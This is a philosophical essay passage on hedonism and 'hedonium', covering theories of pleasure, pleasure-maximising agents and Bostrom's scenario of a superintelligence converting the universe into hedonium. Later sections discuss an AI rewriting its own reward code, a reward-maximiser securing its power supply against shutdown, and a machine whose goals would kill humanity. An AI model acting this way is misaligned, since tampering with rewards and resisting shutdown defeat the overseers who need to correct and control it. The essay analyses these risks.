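Hedonists can accept such a limit. Bramble defines hedonism as the view that two beings who felt the same pleasures and pains must have had equally good lives. This definition does not require adding pleasures up, so a hedonist can say that variety matters, as Bramble does, and that the oyster's second century adds little to its first. She can also say that *Oberon* is better than lemonade, as long as the difference lies in how the two pleasures feel. Mill can use his distinction to defend hedonism only on that condition. If *Oberon* is better because the music is great, or because the listener understands it,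 Mill is counting something besides pleasure as good.

Crisp and Morten Kringelbach, a neuroscientist, doubt that the pleasures themselves feel different. They would expect two kinds of pleasantness to involve two kinds of brain activity, but brain-imaging studies suggest that food, sex, addictive drugs, friends, music and art all activate overlapping reward networks. They conclude that the brain probably "bolts on" much the same pleasure to very different activities. They also report that the pleasures of lemonade and music feel pretty much the same to them. This counts somewhat against Mill, but not decisively, because one brain region can have several functions. Crisp and Kringelbach also allow that thought might change what the pleasure is like, and that for now we can judge this mainly by introspection.

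The scans do not show that the pleasure circuit would feel like anything by itself, because the people in the scanner were also tasting, listening or thinking about someone they love. So even if the brain does add pleasure to experiences as a separate component, a builder of hedonium might not be able to produce pleasure by running that circuit alone.

Mill's distinction also gives less protection against hedonium than it seems to. A builder who agreed with him would not fill the galaxy with oysters or butterflies, but might fill it with copies of one listener hearing the best minute of *Oberon*. Higher pleasures need a mind with imagination and intellect, but it is not obvious that this mind must also have a childhood or a career, or live another day.

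### Pleasure as a feeling and pleasure as an attitude

Whether something as simple as a butterfly, or simpler, can have pleasure depends partly on what pleasure is. According to feeling theories, an experience is a pleasure because of how it feels. Some feeling theorists think that every pleasure contains the same distinctive feeling. Others follow the philosopher Shelly Kagan, who compares pleasantness to the volume of a sound. A bell and a car horn can be equally loud although they sound nothing alike, and an opera and a glass of lemonade might likewise be equally pleasant although the experiences are very different.

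Critics reply that pleasures have no feeling in common. The philosopher Fred Feldman contrasts the warm, drowsy pleasure of sunbathing with the cool, invigorating pleasure of a cold beer. According to attitude theories, both are pleasant because the person having them favours them. For Feldman, a pleasant sensation is one that a person is pleased to be having. Chris Heathwood, another philosopher, argues that for a sensation to be pleasant, the person must want to be having it and believe that she is having it.

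Crisp has defended both an attitude theory and a feeling theory of pleasure. In his workshop draft *Hedonism Reconsidered* (2003), he says that a pleasant experience is one its subject desires because of how it feels. Earlier versions of this idea required her to want the experience to continue, which seems wrong, since someone can enjoy a whiff of perfume that would make her sick if it lasted. The draft requires only that she want the experience while having it. But in *Hedonism reconsidered* (2006), Crisp argues for a feeling theory. One reason to prefer a feeling theory, which Bramble also gives, is that attitude theories seem to get the explanation backwards. We want an orgasm because it feels good, and it would be strange to say the reverse.

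A commenter on the EA Forum essay describes an experience that also seems to favour feeling theories. The commenter had learned to enter the jhanas, meditative states that can include intense physical pleasure. After about ten minutes the pleasure was no less intense but had become boring, and the commenter felt tempted to do something less pleasant. If this report is accurate, a pleasure can stay just as strong while the desire for it fades. An attitude theorist could say that the commenter still wanted the experience but had begun to want something else more.

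Feeling theories allow hedonium to have pleasure because they don't require plans, memories or beliefs. Anything with the right feeling has pleasure, whether it is a butterfly or a lump of engineered matter. But these theories don't specify which arrangements of matter feel anything, which a builder of hedonium would need to know.

Attitude theories are stricter, because they require a mind that can have an attitude toward its own experience. If Heathwood is right, a reward circuit with no beliefs feels no pleasure, and a butterfly is a doubtful case. The man in the looped proposal would clearly meet the requirement, since he very much wants to be hearing what he hears.

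But attitude theories may also allow hedonium that few people would envy. Bramble points out that they imply an experience which is neither pleasant nor painful can become pleasant simply because its subject comes to want it. A builder could then make hedonium by giving each mind a faint hum and an overwhelming desire to be hearing it. Someone who pictured hedonium as the happiest moment of the happiest person who ever lived might be disappointed.

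### Whether hedonium could mean what it says

In a 2015 post, *Hedonium's semantic problem*, the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong argues that hedonium would need a much richer mind than people suppose. He starts with a very crude version, a program that has a counter labelled "My_happiness" and keeps repeating that it has ultimate happiness. If English speakers swapped the meanings of "happiness" and "suffering", the same message would mean that the program had ultimate suffering, although nothing inside it had changed. So the label can't make the program happy, and something else has to connect its symbols to happiness in particular.

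Armstrong thinks that people get this connection from dealing with the world. He compares Napoleon at a battle with a brain that forms by chance and happens to go through the same states. Napoleon's thoughts are about the soldiers in front of him and help him predict what they will do, while the chance brain's thoughts match nothing around it.

Armstrong then asks what it would take for hedonium's thoughts to be about anything. If its bliss includes building on the memory of its happiest experience, it needs a working memory that stores and retrieves many different things, so that an outside analyst could recognise it as memory even if the programmer had labelled it "spatula". If the hedonium expects to become happier, its expectations must sometimes be right and sometimes wrong. But copies that run identically a trillion times have expectations that are always right or always wrong, and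 Armstrong doubts that these are expectations at all. Once the builder has supplied everything that's missing, the result is a population of extremely happy agents who learn, choose and explore. Armstrong probably wouldn't object to that, but he isn't sure "hedonium" is the right word for it.

His argument is convincing for pleasures that involve thoughts, such as nostalgia, hope or pride, but much less so for the pleasure of a warm bath. A newborn baby who has just been fed seems content, and she presumably has no symbol for happiness that could be about the wrong thing. Some readers of the post similarly objected that a theory of what thoughts are about doesn't explain what feels good, and that an animal might be as happy as a person.

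Another reader suggested filling the universe with wireheaded human beings, who would feel real pleasure but have little else. Armstrong replied that people who never use their memories might as well have lost them, and asked in what way they would still be human. But they could feel pleasure whether or not they were still human.

Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini (2025) focus on language agents in their philosophical paper *AI Wellbeing*, which shares its title with the study of "euphorics" by Ren, Li and colleagues. Language agents are existing programs that combine a language model with written records of observations, goals and plans. In a 2023 experiment, a group of these agents lived in a simulated town called Smallville. One had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, so it invited the other residents and asked what activities they would like.

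If pleasure is a feeling, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think such agents probably have none, since they see little reason to expect the agents to have the right kind of experience. If pleasure is an attitude, the agents may already have it, or may need only small changes to have it. For example, on one theory, pleasure is the representation that one's desires are being met better overall than before. A programmer could add a step after each action in which the language model judges how far the action has served the agent's goals. Even an agent with no sensations might be pleased that something is the case, as a shopper is pleased that the store is open, and some hedonists count this as well-being.

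Armstrong's worry about labels applies here too, because a program can store the sentence "I am pleased" without being pleased. The agents in Smallville do better than his happiness counter, since their written goals guide what they do. But if pleasure is felt goodness and these agents feel nothing, then a galaxy full of them would contain no pleasure, even if every party they planned was a success. The butterfly may feel pleasure, though it lacks the agents' plans, memories and neighbours.

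### Accepting the butterflies or requiring a life

A hedonist can accept that if only pleasure is good, and a universe of butterflies contains the most pleasure, then it is the best universe, however odd it looks to us. This position is consistent, and no fact about consciousness could refute it. But hedonists who hold it can't also use the appeal of happy lives to recommend their ideal future, because they aren't promising such lives. Utilitarians often treat ordinary scruples, such as the wish to keep one's hands clean, as rough guides that made sense in simpler conditions, and the essay raises the concern that they might one day dismiss our attachment to lives in the same way.

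One commenter, a hedonistic utilitarian, thought the butterflies were the wrong picture. The commenter expects that doubling a mind's computing resources would more than double its capacity for pleasure. A few vast, interconnected minds with rich experiences would then contain more pleasure than a huge number of tiny ones. Nobody knows whether this is true. If it's false, the commenter has to choose between the rich minds and the greater pleasure, which is the choice the comparison with GDP was meant to force.

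The other reply is that pleasure counts only when it occurs within a life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes views of this general kind, on which nothing is good without pleasure, but pleasure is good only if it meets some further condition. The essay's author would worry less about utilitarians who took this view. But those utilitarians would need to explain why the condition matters, and the natural explanations involve things such as love, understanding or the pursuit of a goal. If those things make the difference, it's hard to maintain that only pleasure is good in itself.

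A philosopher commenting on the essay suggested instead that perhaps happiness matters because it makes individuals' lives go better, and the individuals are what fundamentally matter. This would explain why a pleasure has to belong to someone. It doesn't settle whether the man in the loop, or a butterfly that exists for a moment, counts as someone.

The hedonist would also have to decide what counts as a life. If a life requires beliefs and plans, the pleasures of many animals count for nothing, and few utilitarians would accept that. She could instead require only that a creature last through time and feel one thing after another. That would include the animals and exclude the momentary butterfly, but it would also include Crisp's oyster. A builder who accepted this condition would have a slightly different goal, but would still want as much pleasure as possible and might meet the condition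 by making only oysters.

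## The argument that a maximising agent changes the goal

Suppose that hedonium would feel exactly as good as the best moment of the diner's evening, and that she ordered her tart only for the pleasure of eating it. She still stops after one slice and goes home to finish some work, while the hedonium-builder turns one planet after another into hedonium. Some people conclude that the two have different goals, because wanting some pleasure isn't the same as wanting as much as possible.

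This argument starts from the premise that both agents want pleasure, so it is about the structure of the goal. The builder has a single aim and maximises it, and these two features affect what it does in different ways.

### Why people stop

*The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains* gives the example of someone eating bread. The first four slices are pleasant, the fifth and sixth are neutral, and eating more after the seventh is painful. Evolution may explain why appetites work like this. On his website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik points out that an animal that learns from rewards but never gets bored may keep returning to one source of reward until it dies of exhaustion or dehydration. A tenth meal also does less for an animal's chances of reproducing than the first, so we would expect it to be less rewarding.

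A diner who loses interest in bread after the fourth slice could still be a maximiser. An agent that wanted only to get as much pleasure as it could would also stop there, because it could get more pleasure elsewhere. We can tell the agent and an ordinary diner apart only by what they do next. The agent would move on to the cheese, the wine and a hot bath, and would do something unpleasant only to get more pleasure later. The ordinary diner goes home to work partly because she has had enough pleasure for one evening and cares about other things.

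Pearce doubts that people ever get enough of the best pleasures. They rarely complain that sexual ecstasy lasts too long, and men in particular seem to find it too short and too infrequent. If it could last indefinitely and were far more intense than any human orgasm, perhaps no one would want it to stop while it was going on. But they might still prefer not to start. Some people also tire of strong pleasures, like the meditator who grew bored after ten minutes although the pleasure hadn't faded.

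Pleasure may have an upper limit. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* mentions Epicurean views that the complete absence of pain is the "limit of pleasure". It also describes a theory of motivation in which people mainly try to satisfy bothersome needs, so someone who is perfectly content has no greater pleasure to reach. A maximiser that accepted such a view would not try to make a contented mind happier, but it would keep going because it could always make another contented mind.

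A designer could instead put the limit in the machine's goal, so that it aims for 50 units of pleasure and no more. The machine still might not stop. If it tried to be as certain as possible that the 50 units existed, it could use all its remaining resources to recount and guard them. To behave like the diner, who doesn't keep checking that she enjoyed her tart, it would also have to stop once it was fairly sure.

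### An illustration with 100 units of resources

Other aims can also limit how much pleasure an agent pursues, but they don't always. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

An agent divides 100 units of resources among pleasure, knowledge and friendship, giving x units to pleasure, y to knowledge and z to friendship. At first, each unit of resources produces one unit of whichever good it is used for. Then a new technology raises the yield for pleasure to 100 units per unit of resources, while the yields for knowledge and friendship stay the same.

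Suppose the agent measures value by adding up the logarithms of the three amounts. Logarithms grow very slowly, so that going from 10 units of something to 100 adds only as much value as going from 1 to 10. After the change in price, the agent wants to make this sum as large as possible:

log(100x) + log y + log z

Since log(100x) equals log 100 + log x, the new technology adds the same amount to the total however the agent divides its resources. The agent therefore has no reason to change the division, and each aim still gets a third.

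Suppose instead that the agent adds up the square roots of the three amounts. Square roots also grow more slowly as the amounts increase, but less slowly than logarithms do. The sum is now:

√(100x) + √y + √z = 10√x + √y + √z

At the best division, the agent can't gain by moving a little of its resources from one aim to another. This happens when 10/√x = 1/√y = 1/√z, so pleasure must get 100 times as much as either knowledge or friendship. That gives pleasure about 98 units and the other two just under one each.

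An agent that cares only about pleasure spends all 100 units on it. An agent with three final goals also spends all 100 units on pleasure if it just adds up the three amounts.

| What the agent values | Resources for pleasure | For knowledge | For friendship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of logarithms | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Sum of square roots | 98.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Plain sum of the three | 100 | 0 | 0 |
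| Pleasure only | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The number of aims matters, but so does how fast returns diminish, meaning how quickly each further unit loses value. If they diminish slowly or not at all, an agent with plural goals may end up near the same extreme as an agent with one. Giving extra weight to the other goals may not prevent this. If the agent with the plain sum counted a unit of friendship as worth ten units of pleasure, it would still put all its resources into pleasure, because a unit of friendship takes 100 times as many resources to produce.

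If returns diminish even faster than they do under a logarithmic value function, the agent puts fewer resources into pleasure when pleasure becomes easier to produce. For example, let the value of having q units of something be −1/q, which rises towards zero but never reaches it. The agent then puts about 5 units of resources into pleasure and about 48 each into knowledge and friendship. It still has around 476 units of pleasure, compared with 33 before the change. Similarly, when salt becomes very cheap, people use as much as they like and spend the savings on something else.

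Before pleasure became easier to get, the agents with logarithmic and square-root utility functions made exactly the same choices. If we watched the diner divide her time between friends, books and desserts, we couldn't tell which agent she resembled. She might not know either, because pleasure has never been that easy to get.

Pummer (2017) raises a related problem for pluralism about well-being, the view that more than one kind of thing is good for a person in itself. He considers "lopsided lives", which are very high in some goods and very low in others. The square-root agent would produce such a life if it used its resources on one person. As Pummer notes, most pluralists accept that pleasure is one of the goods, so they can't dismiss this life's enormous pleasure as worthless. They could say that the value of extra pleasure diminishes quickly, or that a good life needs some minimum of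 friendship and knowledge which no amount of pleasure can replace. But an agent that accepted the second answer might supply only that minimum and use the rest of its resources on pleasure.

The agent with logarithms is also a maximiser, so it is less modest than it looks. If it controlled a galaxy, it would use all of it and devote a third to pleasure. Someone alarmed by a galaxy of hedonium would probably not be much reassured by a third of one.

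### The most pleasure per unit of cost

A maximiser that wants pleasure to exist, whoever feels it, has to decide who should feel it. It does this by comparing possible bearers of pleasure on one measure:

extra pleasure produced ÷ resources used

Suppose that a unit of resources would give the diner 1 unit of pleasure, a hungry stranger 3, and a purpose-built digital mind 1,000. The maximiser gives the first unit to the digital mind. As long as the mind gets more than 3 units of pleasure from each further unit of resources, the maximiser gives it the rest too. The diner, by contrast, orders the tart because she wants to eat it, even if she notices that the man at the next table is hungrier.

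Nozick imagined "utility monsters", beings who gain enormously more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. Barabo explains that, by definition, whatever is best for the monster also produces the greatest total utility. Utilitarianism therefore seems to require the monster to act as a pure egoist and everyone else to sacrifice themselves to it. A hedonium-builder can design such a monster. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, which assumes that suitably designed AI could be conscious, describes a hopeful future of lives without pain or disease, "bubbling over with happiness". Someone could welcome minds like these without wanting to give them everything. Only a maximiser is committed to giving them everything, and whether it would be right to do so at the expense of existing people is a separate question.

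The ratio of pleasure to resources also explains why the builder leaves so much out. All the shortcuts that Bostrom lists, such as omitting language or having many minds share their machinery, reduce the resources needed for the same pleasure. The builder would include memory and friendship if that were the most efficient way to produce pleasure. The diner's pleasures come with memories and friends because human pleasures usually do, and she has never had a reason to look for the most efficient version. So an agent can seek pleasure, as she does, and still produce something unlike any pleasure she has known, simply because it is looking for the best ratio.

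If the agent also counts pain as bad, it needs to know how much energy pain takes to produce. In his post on Reflective Disequilibrium, Shulman asked whether pleasure and pain are equally energy-efficient, and assumed by default that they are. The commenter who disagreed argued partly from entropy, which is roughly a measure of disorder. Far more physical states are deadly than healthy. If pain goes with disorder and pleasure with order, pleasure will take more energy to create and maintain.

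Shulman replied that the designer of an artificial mind wouldn't have to attach pain to injury and malfunction, as evolution did. Connecting pain quite directly to particular nerves also made evolutionary sense, because a burn happens at one spot and is easy to detect, while the things that are good for an animal are harder to identify. None of this has to apply to hedonium.

The commenter answered that it depends on whether the mind is cut off from the world. If a mind has accurate information and is pleased only when the universe really is arranged as it would like, someone has to arrange the universe first, which could take a great deal of energy. Hedonium as Bostrom describes it doesn't need that energy because it perceives nothing, but a population of scientists who enjoy only real discoveries would need it.

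Another commenter thought the amounts of pleasure and pain might be linked, because if a powerful group openly wanted to make hedonium, its rivals could threaten to create extreme suffering unless it handed over resources. Trying to maximise pleasure might then lead to more pain. Someone else asked whether promises of extreme pleasure wouldn't be just as common as threats. The diner's fondness for tarts doesn't give anyone that kind of power over her.

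The philosopher Simon Knutsson (2017) doubts that Shulman's question has a clear meaning. He asks us to imagine comparing the energy-efficiency of fear and pride, measured in "fearons" and "pridons". We couldn't say which takes less energy per unit until someone defined the units. He thinks pleasure and pain raise the same problem, and that it isn't clear whether they come in quantities we can add and subtract.

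One proposal is to define a unit of pleasure as the smallest difference that a person can notice. This might work in an experiment on moderate human pleasures. But Knutsson points out that hardware optimised to produce as many noticeable differences as possible might not seem to feel especially good or bad. We might think that it met the definition without producing much pleasure. He also notes that hardware for pain might be easier to design than hardware for pleasure, even if both were equally efficient once built.

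Shulman suggested using evidence such as the choices people make between pleasures and pains, or the number of neurons involved, and thought it seemed to support the symmetry. Knutsson asks how it does, since we still need to know which amount of pleasure to compare with which amount of pain. Evidence from animals may not favour symmetry either. In *The Asymmetrical Contributions of Pleasure and Pain To Animal Welfare*, Shriver uses neuroscience to argue that pleasure and pain aren't simply opposite ends of one scale.

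The diner doesn't need any of these units. She can prefer the tart to the cheesecake without knowing by how much, or whether a warm glow all over her body contains more pleasure than an equally intense glow in one hand. A maximiser choosing between billions of possible minds has to settle such questions. Two machines that maximised pleasure but measured it differently might fill their galaxies with very different things. The builder's goal is therefore much more specific than the diner's, and the diner's wish for a pleasant evening doesn't determine which version of that goal she would accept.

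### Many faint pleasures or a few intense ones

Hedonium may not feel as intensely good as people naturally imagine. Knutsson observes that a hedonistic utilitarian wants the largest total of pleasure, which may not require the greatest intensity. A builder could stack units of pleasure in one mind or spread them over many minds, and Knutsson considers it an open question which would produce more.

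The answer depends on how quickly costs rise. Trammell (2019), in *The potatium shockwave*, considers robots that copy themselves, spread through the universe and produce hedonium. He argues that if the costs of creating experiences are convex, which means that each further improvement costs more than the one before, the robots should not optimise every planet fully. They would produce more welfare in total by creating a mix of mediocre experiences. (The title presumably alludes to "muzak and potatoes", the philosopher Derek Parfit's phrase for the contents of lives that are barely worth living.)

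A finite time horizon changes the advice. Spreading further through space brings diminishing returns, so Trammell concludes that the robots should then generally bring each place closer to the optimum. Similarly, a café owner with a year left on her lease may do better to improve the café she has than to open another across town.

A separate example with invented numbers shows how convex costs can favour mediocrity. Suppose it costs 4 units of resources to run a mind at all, and that giving it pleasure of intensity i costs another i². A builder with 800 units of resources has these options, among others:

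| Intensity of pleasure | Cost of each mind | Number of minds | Total pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 160 | 160 |
| 2 | 8 | 100 | 200 |
| 6 | 40 | 20 | 120 |
| 14 | 200 | 4 | 56 |

The builder spends most of its resources on running minds at intensity 1, and nearly all of them on making a few minds slightly happier at intensity 14. The best intensity is 2, the square root of the resources needed to run one mind. If minds took fewer resources to run, the builder should make more of them and give each one less pleasure. If they took none, total pleasure would keep rising as the pleasure in each mind decreased.

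The result reverses if intensity i requires only i units instead of i². A hundred minds at intensity 4 would then produce a total of 400, while a single mind at intensity 796 would produce 796. Nobody knows which pattern real minds would follow, or whether either is close.

If costs are convex, though, the builder differs from a heroin user in more than scale. A person who takes heroin for the high wants a strong pleasure, and would be disappointed to receive a thousandth of it, even knowing that thousands of other minds had received the rest. The builder would make that exchange if it increased total pleasure.

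### Reward signals and pleasure in the world

An agent that maximises its own reward signal also differs from one that maximises pleasure in the world. Tomasik explains this by comparing simple and sophisticated minds. A simple learner seeks certain inputs, such as the taste of sugar. A robot that learns to seek light this way may end up pressed against a light bulb forever. Tomasik expects such machines to get stuck and accomplish little of importance.

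More sophisticated agents have beliefs about the world and want it to be a certain way. Tomasik represents a person's goals as a weighted sum, for example:

value = own happiness + 0.5 × each child's happiness + 0.3 × spouse's happiness + 0.1 × best friend's happiness

People may also care about justice, art or knowledge, which would add further terms to the sum. Tomasik adapts Nozick's experience machine so that it makes a user believe that she, her family and the whole world are perfectly happy. This would satisfy the first term. But it would do nothing for her children, so she would probably refuse if she understood the offer. If someone plugged her in anyway, she wouldn't mind afterwards, because she would think that everyone was fine.

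An AI might face a similar choice if it could rewrite its own code so that it always reported the highest possible reward. If its goal is to maximise reported reward, this rewrite is the quickest and surest way to achieve it. But if its goal concerns the outside world, it will expect the rewrite to stop it from working on that goal, so it will try hard to avoid making the change, even by accident.

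Tomasik thinks the difference depends roughly on whether the agent judges an action by the standard it has before acting or the one it will have afterwards. An agent that uses the later standard can rewrite it to give itself a perfect score, while one that uses its current standard would judge that rewrite a disaster. He calls his argument speculative, and says he has heard of AI systems that wireheaded themselves.

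The hedonium-builder's goal is for bliss to exist in the outside world. It would refuse a button that only made it believe the galaxy was full of bliss, much as Yudkowsky refused the pills that would simulate a discovery. In this respect it is more like a parent or a campaigner than a drug user.

The machine that rewrites its own reward is more like a drug user, because it can get its reward by changing its own state. The comparison is loose, though, because heroin can feel very good, while a high number in a computer's memory may not feel like anything. The drug user may also be a parent who would refuse Tomasik's machine for her children's sake.

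If a person wants only her own pleasure, an electrode that actually gives her pleasure fulfils her goal. But she would have a reason to refuse an electrode that merely made her believe she was having pleasure, if that is possible. So wireheading defeats some goals and fulfils others, depending on what the agent wants.

Hedonium resembles a wirehead, but the machine that builds it may never stimulate anything in itself, so it would be a mistake to call the builder a wirehead. The difference also affects how the two kinds of machine would behave. Tomasik expects that machines with goals about the world, if clever enough to take control of Earth's resources, would usually go on to colonise space, because almost any such goal is easier to achieve with more resources. A machine whose only goal was its own signal might stay on Earth. It might still be dangerous if it were intelligent and aimed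 to make the signal last as long as possible, since it would have a reason to secure its power supply against anyone who might switch it off.

### Products designed for craving

Engineered food and drugs fall between the diner and these machines. Tomasik mentions a friend's suggestion that society is moving towards wireheading, with junk food, films, video games and sex with birth control. These all satisfy drives that evolved because they helped people survive and reproduce, though the drives now serve that purpose less well or not at all. A drive can be quite easy to satisfy artificially. For example, the part of an animal's brain that makes sugar taste good is a very simple model of the world, so a convincing artificial sweetener can trigger the same response.

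A person can discover such products by luck, but a company can also search for them. Imagine a snack manufacturer that tests a thousand recipes and keeps whichever one people buy most often. One customer has a job, friends and some concern for her health, and has never decided to eat as many crisps as possible. Getting tired of bread keeps her from eating too much of it, but the manufacturer sells more of a recipe she doesn't get tired of, so its search tends to remove that protection. She may come to behave a little like a maximiser, although her goals haven't changed, because the manufacturer is optimising the food she is offered.

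Similarly, a drug seller who adjusted the dose so that users came back sooner would be optimising for purchases, though the users might hope every day to stop. It would be odd to explain the users' behaviour by saying they had adopted the goal of maximising pleasure.

The manufacturer hasn't adopted that goal either. It wants sales, which often go with pleasure because people tend to buy what they enjoy. But a recipe could increase sales without increasing pleasure if it made people want more without enjoying it more. A later section discusses the evidence that wanting and liking sometimes diverge. If customers enjoyed one recipe more but bought another more often, the manufacturer would choose the one they bought more often, while a pleasure-maximiser would choose the one they enjoyed more, unless the extra purchases of the other produced more pleasure overall.

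This limits what we can learn from industry about the hedonium-builder. Someone who hates what junk food does to people may be objecting to companies that don't care whether their customers are happy, whereas the builder cares only about happiness. Both maximise one thing and have more resources than the people they affect. Another difference is that the manufacturer has to work with customers as they are, but the builder can redesign them or make new ones who need less.

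### Whether the difference is only one of means

A defender of the no-difference argument can reply that these are differences in means and power, not in the goal. The diner stops after one slice because she is full, and goes home to work because she needs the money. She can't fill planets with pleasure, so she doesn't. If she could produce pleasure easily, never got bored and had a galaxy to fill, perhaps she would do what the builder does.

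Some of the differences are certainly of this kind. Getting tired of bread is a fact about how people get pleasure, and so is the amount of resources needed to produce that pleasure. The square-root agent shows how much these facts can explain, because its goals stay the same when the new technology arrives, yet it goes from using a third of its resources on pleasure to using nearly all of them. If the diner's goals are like that, she has always been disposed to want something close to the builder's galaxy, and she hasn't found out only because pleasure has taken so many resources to produce. She might be horrified to learn this, which would be some evidence that she isn't like the square-root agent, or might lead her to change her mind about what she values.

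But other differences belong to the goal. If the diner cares about her friends for their own sake, values extra pleasure less when there is already a lot of it, or sometimes has enough, that is a fact about what she wants, not about her means. Giving her an extra galaxy wouldn't remove these features, although it might make some of them matter less.

The defender can still say that the diner and the builder both want pleasure, and this seems right. But if one person wants enough money to retire on and another wants all the money in the world, we would not usually say they have the same goal.

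We can also test the reply by taking away the builder's power and giving it only what the diner has that evening, two free hours and forty pounds. It would go to the restaurant only if it couldn't find a better use for the money. It might buy dinner for several hungry strangers, or donate the money to research on hedonium. If it did go out with the diner's friends, it would leave as soon as it thought of a way to produce more pleasure somewhere else, even if one of them was telling it about her divorce.

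## Whether scale changes the moral verdict

A hedonistic utilitarian can defend the builder even when it abandons a friend during her divorce. *Hedonistic Act Utilitarianism* (Rosenqvist, 2020) applies the view to single acts, holding that an act is right because no alternative would have left a better balance of pleasure over pain. The friend's distress counts, but so does the pleasure of everyone the builder could help in the meantime.

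If an hour of bliss is good, a second hour in someone else's life seems just as good, and nothing about the trillionth hour makes it worth less than the first. A trillion hours are then a trillion times as good as one. The optimiser also compares well with a heroin user, who spends his money and health on his own pleasure, because it works for everyone else's and may never feel any itself. We admire people who give up their evenings to cook for strangers, and a utilitarian will ask why we recoil from an agent that does something similar for a galaxy.

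Some critics answer that nobody experiences the total happiness. On this view, ten billion happy people are no better than ten million, because each person has only her own life. The utilitarian can reply by supposing that we had to create either one person who would be tortured for a century or a billion such people. It would surely matter which we chose, although each victim would suffer the same amount either way. If numbers count for pain, it is hard to see why they wouldn't count for pleasure. This is a strong reply to the claim that numbers never matter, but it doesn't prove that they matter in strict proportion, since a person could think a trillion happy minds much better than one without thinking them a trillion times better.

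Valuing futures in strict proportion to the pleasure they contain also leads to strange bets. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) measures the value of a future by the gambles that would be worth taking for it. One future is more than twice as good as another if a 50% chance of it, with extinction soon otherwise, is better than the other for certain. The paper also describes a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people at a time live free and wonderfully happy lives with almost no suffering. Suppose we could make hedonium with a trillion times as much pleasure as this utopia. A one-in-a-billion chance of the hedonium, with extinction otherwise, would have a thousand times the expected pleasure of the utopia for certain, so a utilitarian who maximises expected pleasure would have to take the bet. The diner considering another glass of wine doesn't face a bet like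 this, because she can feel only so much pleasure.

### Pearce's shockwave and gradients of bliss

Pearce describes a "utilitronium shockwave", in which self-copying probes spread at nearly the speed of light and convert our galaxy, then its neighbours, into utilitronium until the expansion of the universe puts the rest out of reach. He thinks utilitarians overlooked this possibility because their theory began as an ethic for legislators, who could not rebuild matter. They also can't dismiss it as remote, since they value a pleasure in a thousand years as much as one today. Pearce argues that if the shockwave is feasible, utilitarians seem to have a duty to start working towards it now. He asks whether it would really be outrageous to see the history of life so far as stepping stones to it.

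One recent defender of the shockwave accepts that duty and insists that the argument isn't meant to discredit utilitarianism. On this reasoning, even slightly raising the odds of a shockwave would do more good than almost any other project. Others replied that nobody could make hedonium for centuries, so its supporters should work on what it would require, such as human survival and better spaceflight. If so, someone who wants to fill the universe with hedonium should do much the same things this century as someone who wants to fill it with novelists.

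Pearce thinks that, for the foreseeable future, even strict utilitarians must instead work for what he calls gradients of intelligent bliss. People would still feel better or worse depending on what happened to them, but their worst moments might be richer than the best moments anyone has today. Intelligence requires this variation. Brain stimulation that is equally rewarding whatever happens carries no information, so someone receiving it would have no reason to notice that the kitchen was on fire. An endless orgasm also isn't about anything, so Pearce expects natural selection to work against minds disposed to enjoy one all day. Minds with gradients could look after themselves and their surroundings indefinitely. He adds that the prospect of utilitronium motivates hardly anyone except a rare "hyper-systematiser" who likes its simplicity.

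These reasons are all practical, and they would no longer apply once a machine could guard the hedonium and put out the fires. A utilitarian who accepts them values varied, intelligent happiness more as a safeguard than for its own sake.

Pearce is a negative utilitarian, for whom only the abolition of suffering ultimately matters. In the Blog of the APA's *What It's Like to Be a Philosopher* (2023), he says he wouldn't hesitate, given the chance, to start a utilitronium shockwave or a vacuum phase transition, a hypothetical change in the laws of physics that would destroy everything it reached. His willingness to start the shockwave therefore doesn't show that he thinks the pleasure would justify it. In Pearce and Joy's *The Hedonistic Imperative* (2025), an interview, he denies plotting to end the world and argues that the classical view is in one respect more dangerous than his own. A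 negative utilitarian has no duties left once suffering is gone, he argues, but a classical utilitarian would still want a superintelligence to obliterate a blissful civilisation if it could put something more blissful in its place.

### Bostrom's scenario and the Milky Way

In Bostrom's version, we build a superintelligence and, because people disagree about morality, tell it to work out what is morally right and act accordingly. If it concludes that hedonistic utilitarianism is true, it might convert the accessible universe into hedonium. Human brains are inefficient producers of pleasure, and even running them as software would waste computing power, so we would probably all die, even if the machine had no ill will towards us.

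Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, lists three conditions that must hold before a machine would maximise pleasure on its own initiative: an objective morality exists, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover it, and discovering it compels the agent to obey. All three are controversial. If hedonistic utilitarianism is true but a machine can know this without being motivated by it, then the designers decide what the machine will do. They would have to choose between what is best for humanity and what is best for the universe.

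Bostrom suggests a compromise in which the machine could convert everything except a small preserve, say the Milky Way, where humans and animals could flourish for billions of years. By his count, this leaves a hundred billion galaxies for hedonium, so the preserve is about one hundred-billionth of the galaxies.

The true share is probably larger, because most of the galaxies we can see are already too far away to reach. *A Map of the Universe* puts about 170 billion bright galaxies in the observable universe. On its scale, the edge of what we can see lies at a distance of 3.38, while a light signal sent today will never get further than 1.12. The reachable share of the volume is therefore:

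(1.12 ÷ 3.38)³ ≈ 0.036

That leaves roughly six billion bright galaxies, including the Milky Way. The preserve is now the same fraction of the total as five milliseconds is of a year, but this change hardly affects Bostrom's point.

Bostrom admits that anyone who prefers the compromise doesn't put morality above everything else, but he thinks they can still give it great weight. Häggström disputed this in 2014, arguing that we should judge the choice only by what happens inside the Milky Way, because the two options are the same everywhere else. For illustration, he supposes that the preserve would support 10²⁴ thriving beings, and that hedonium in the same space would support 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. By the utilitarian standard, choosing the preserve would then be worse than every wrong that anyone has committed on Earth. A murderer can't excuse himself by pointing out that seven billion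 other people are still alive, and Häggström doubts that the hedonium in other galaxies is any better as an excuse. He still shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve, and concedes that if the choice were really his, the argument from fractions might win him over.

A commenter on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 24* (2015), a post for a reading group on Bostrom's book, was mildly shocked that anyone would object to leaving humanity one galaxy. The commenter thought it would be inhuman to refuse us that if we had built a safe superintelligence and filled nearly all the rest of the universe with good things. The commenter added that we are uncertain about morality, and that people might take more care in building the machine if they expect it to leave them some room. The commenter also argued that the universe may be infinite, in which case losing one galaxy's hedonium makes no difference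 to the total. Someone else pointed out that no finite act would make a difference in an infinite universe, so this argument would excuse anything.

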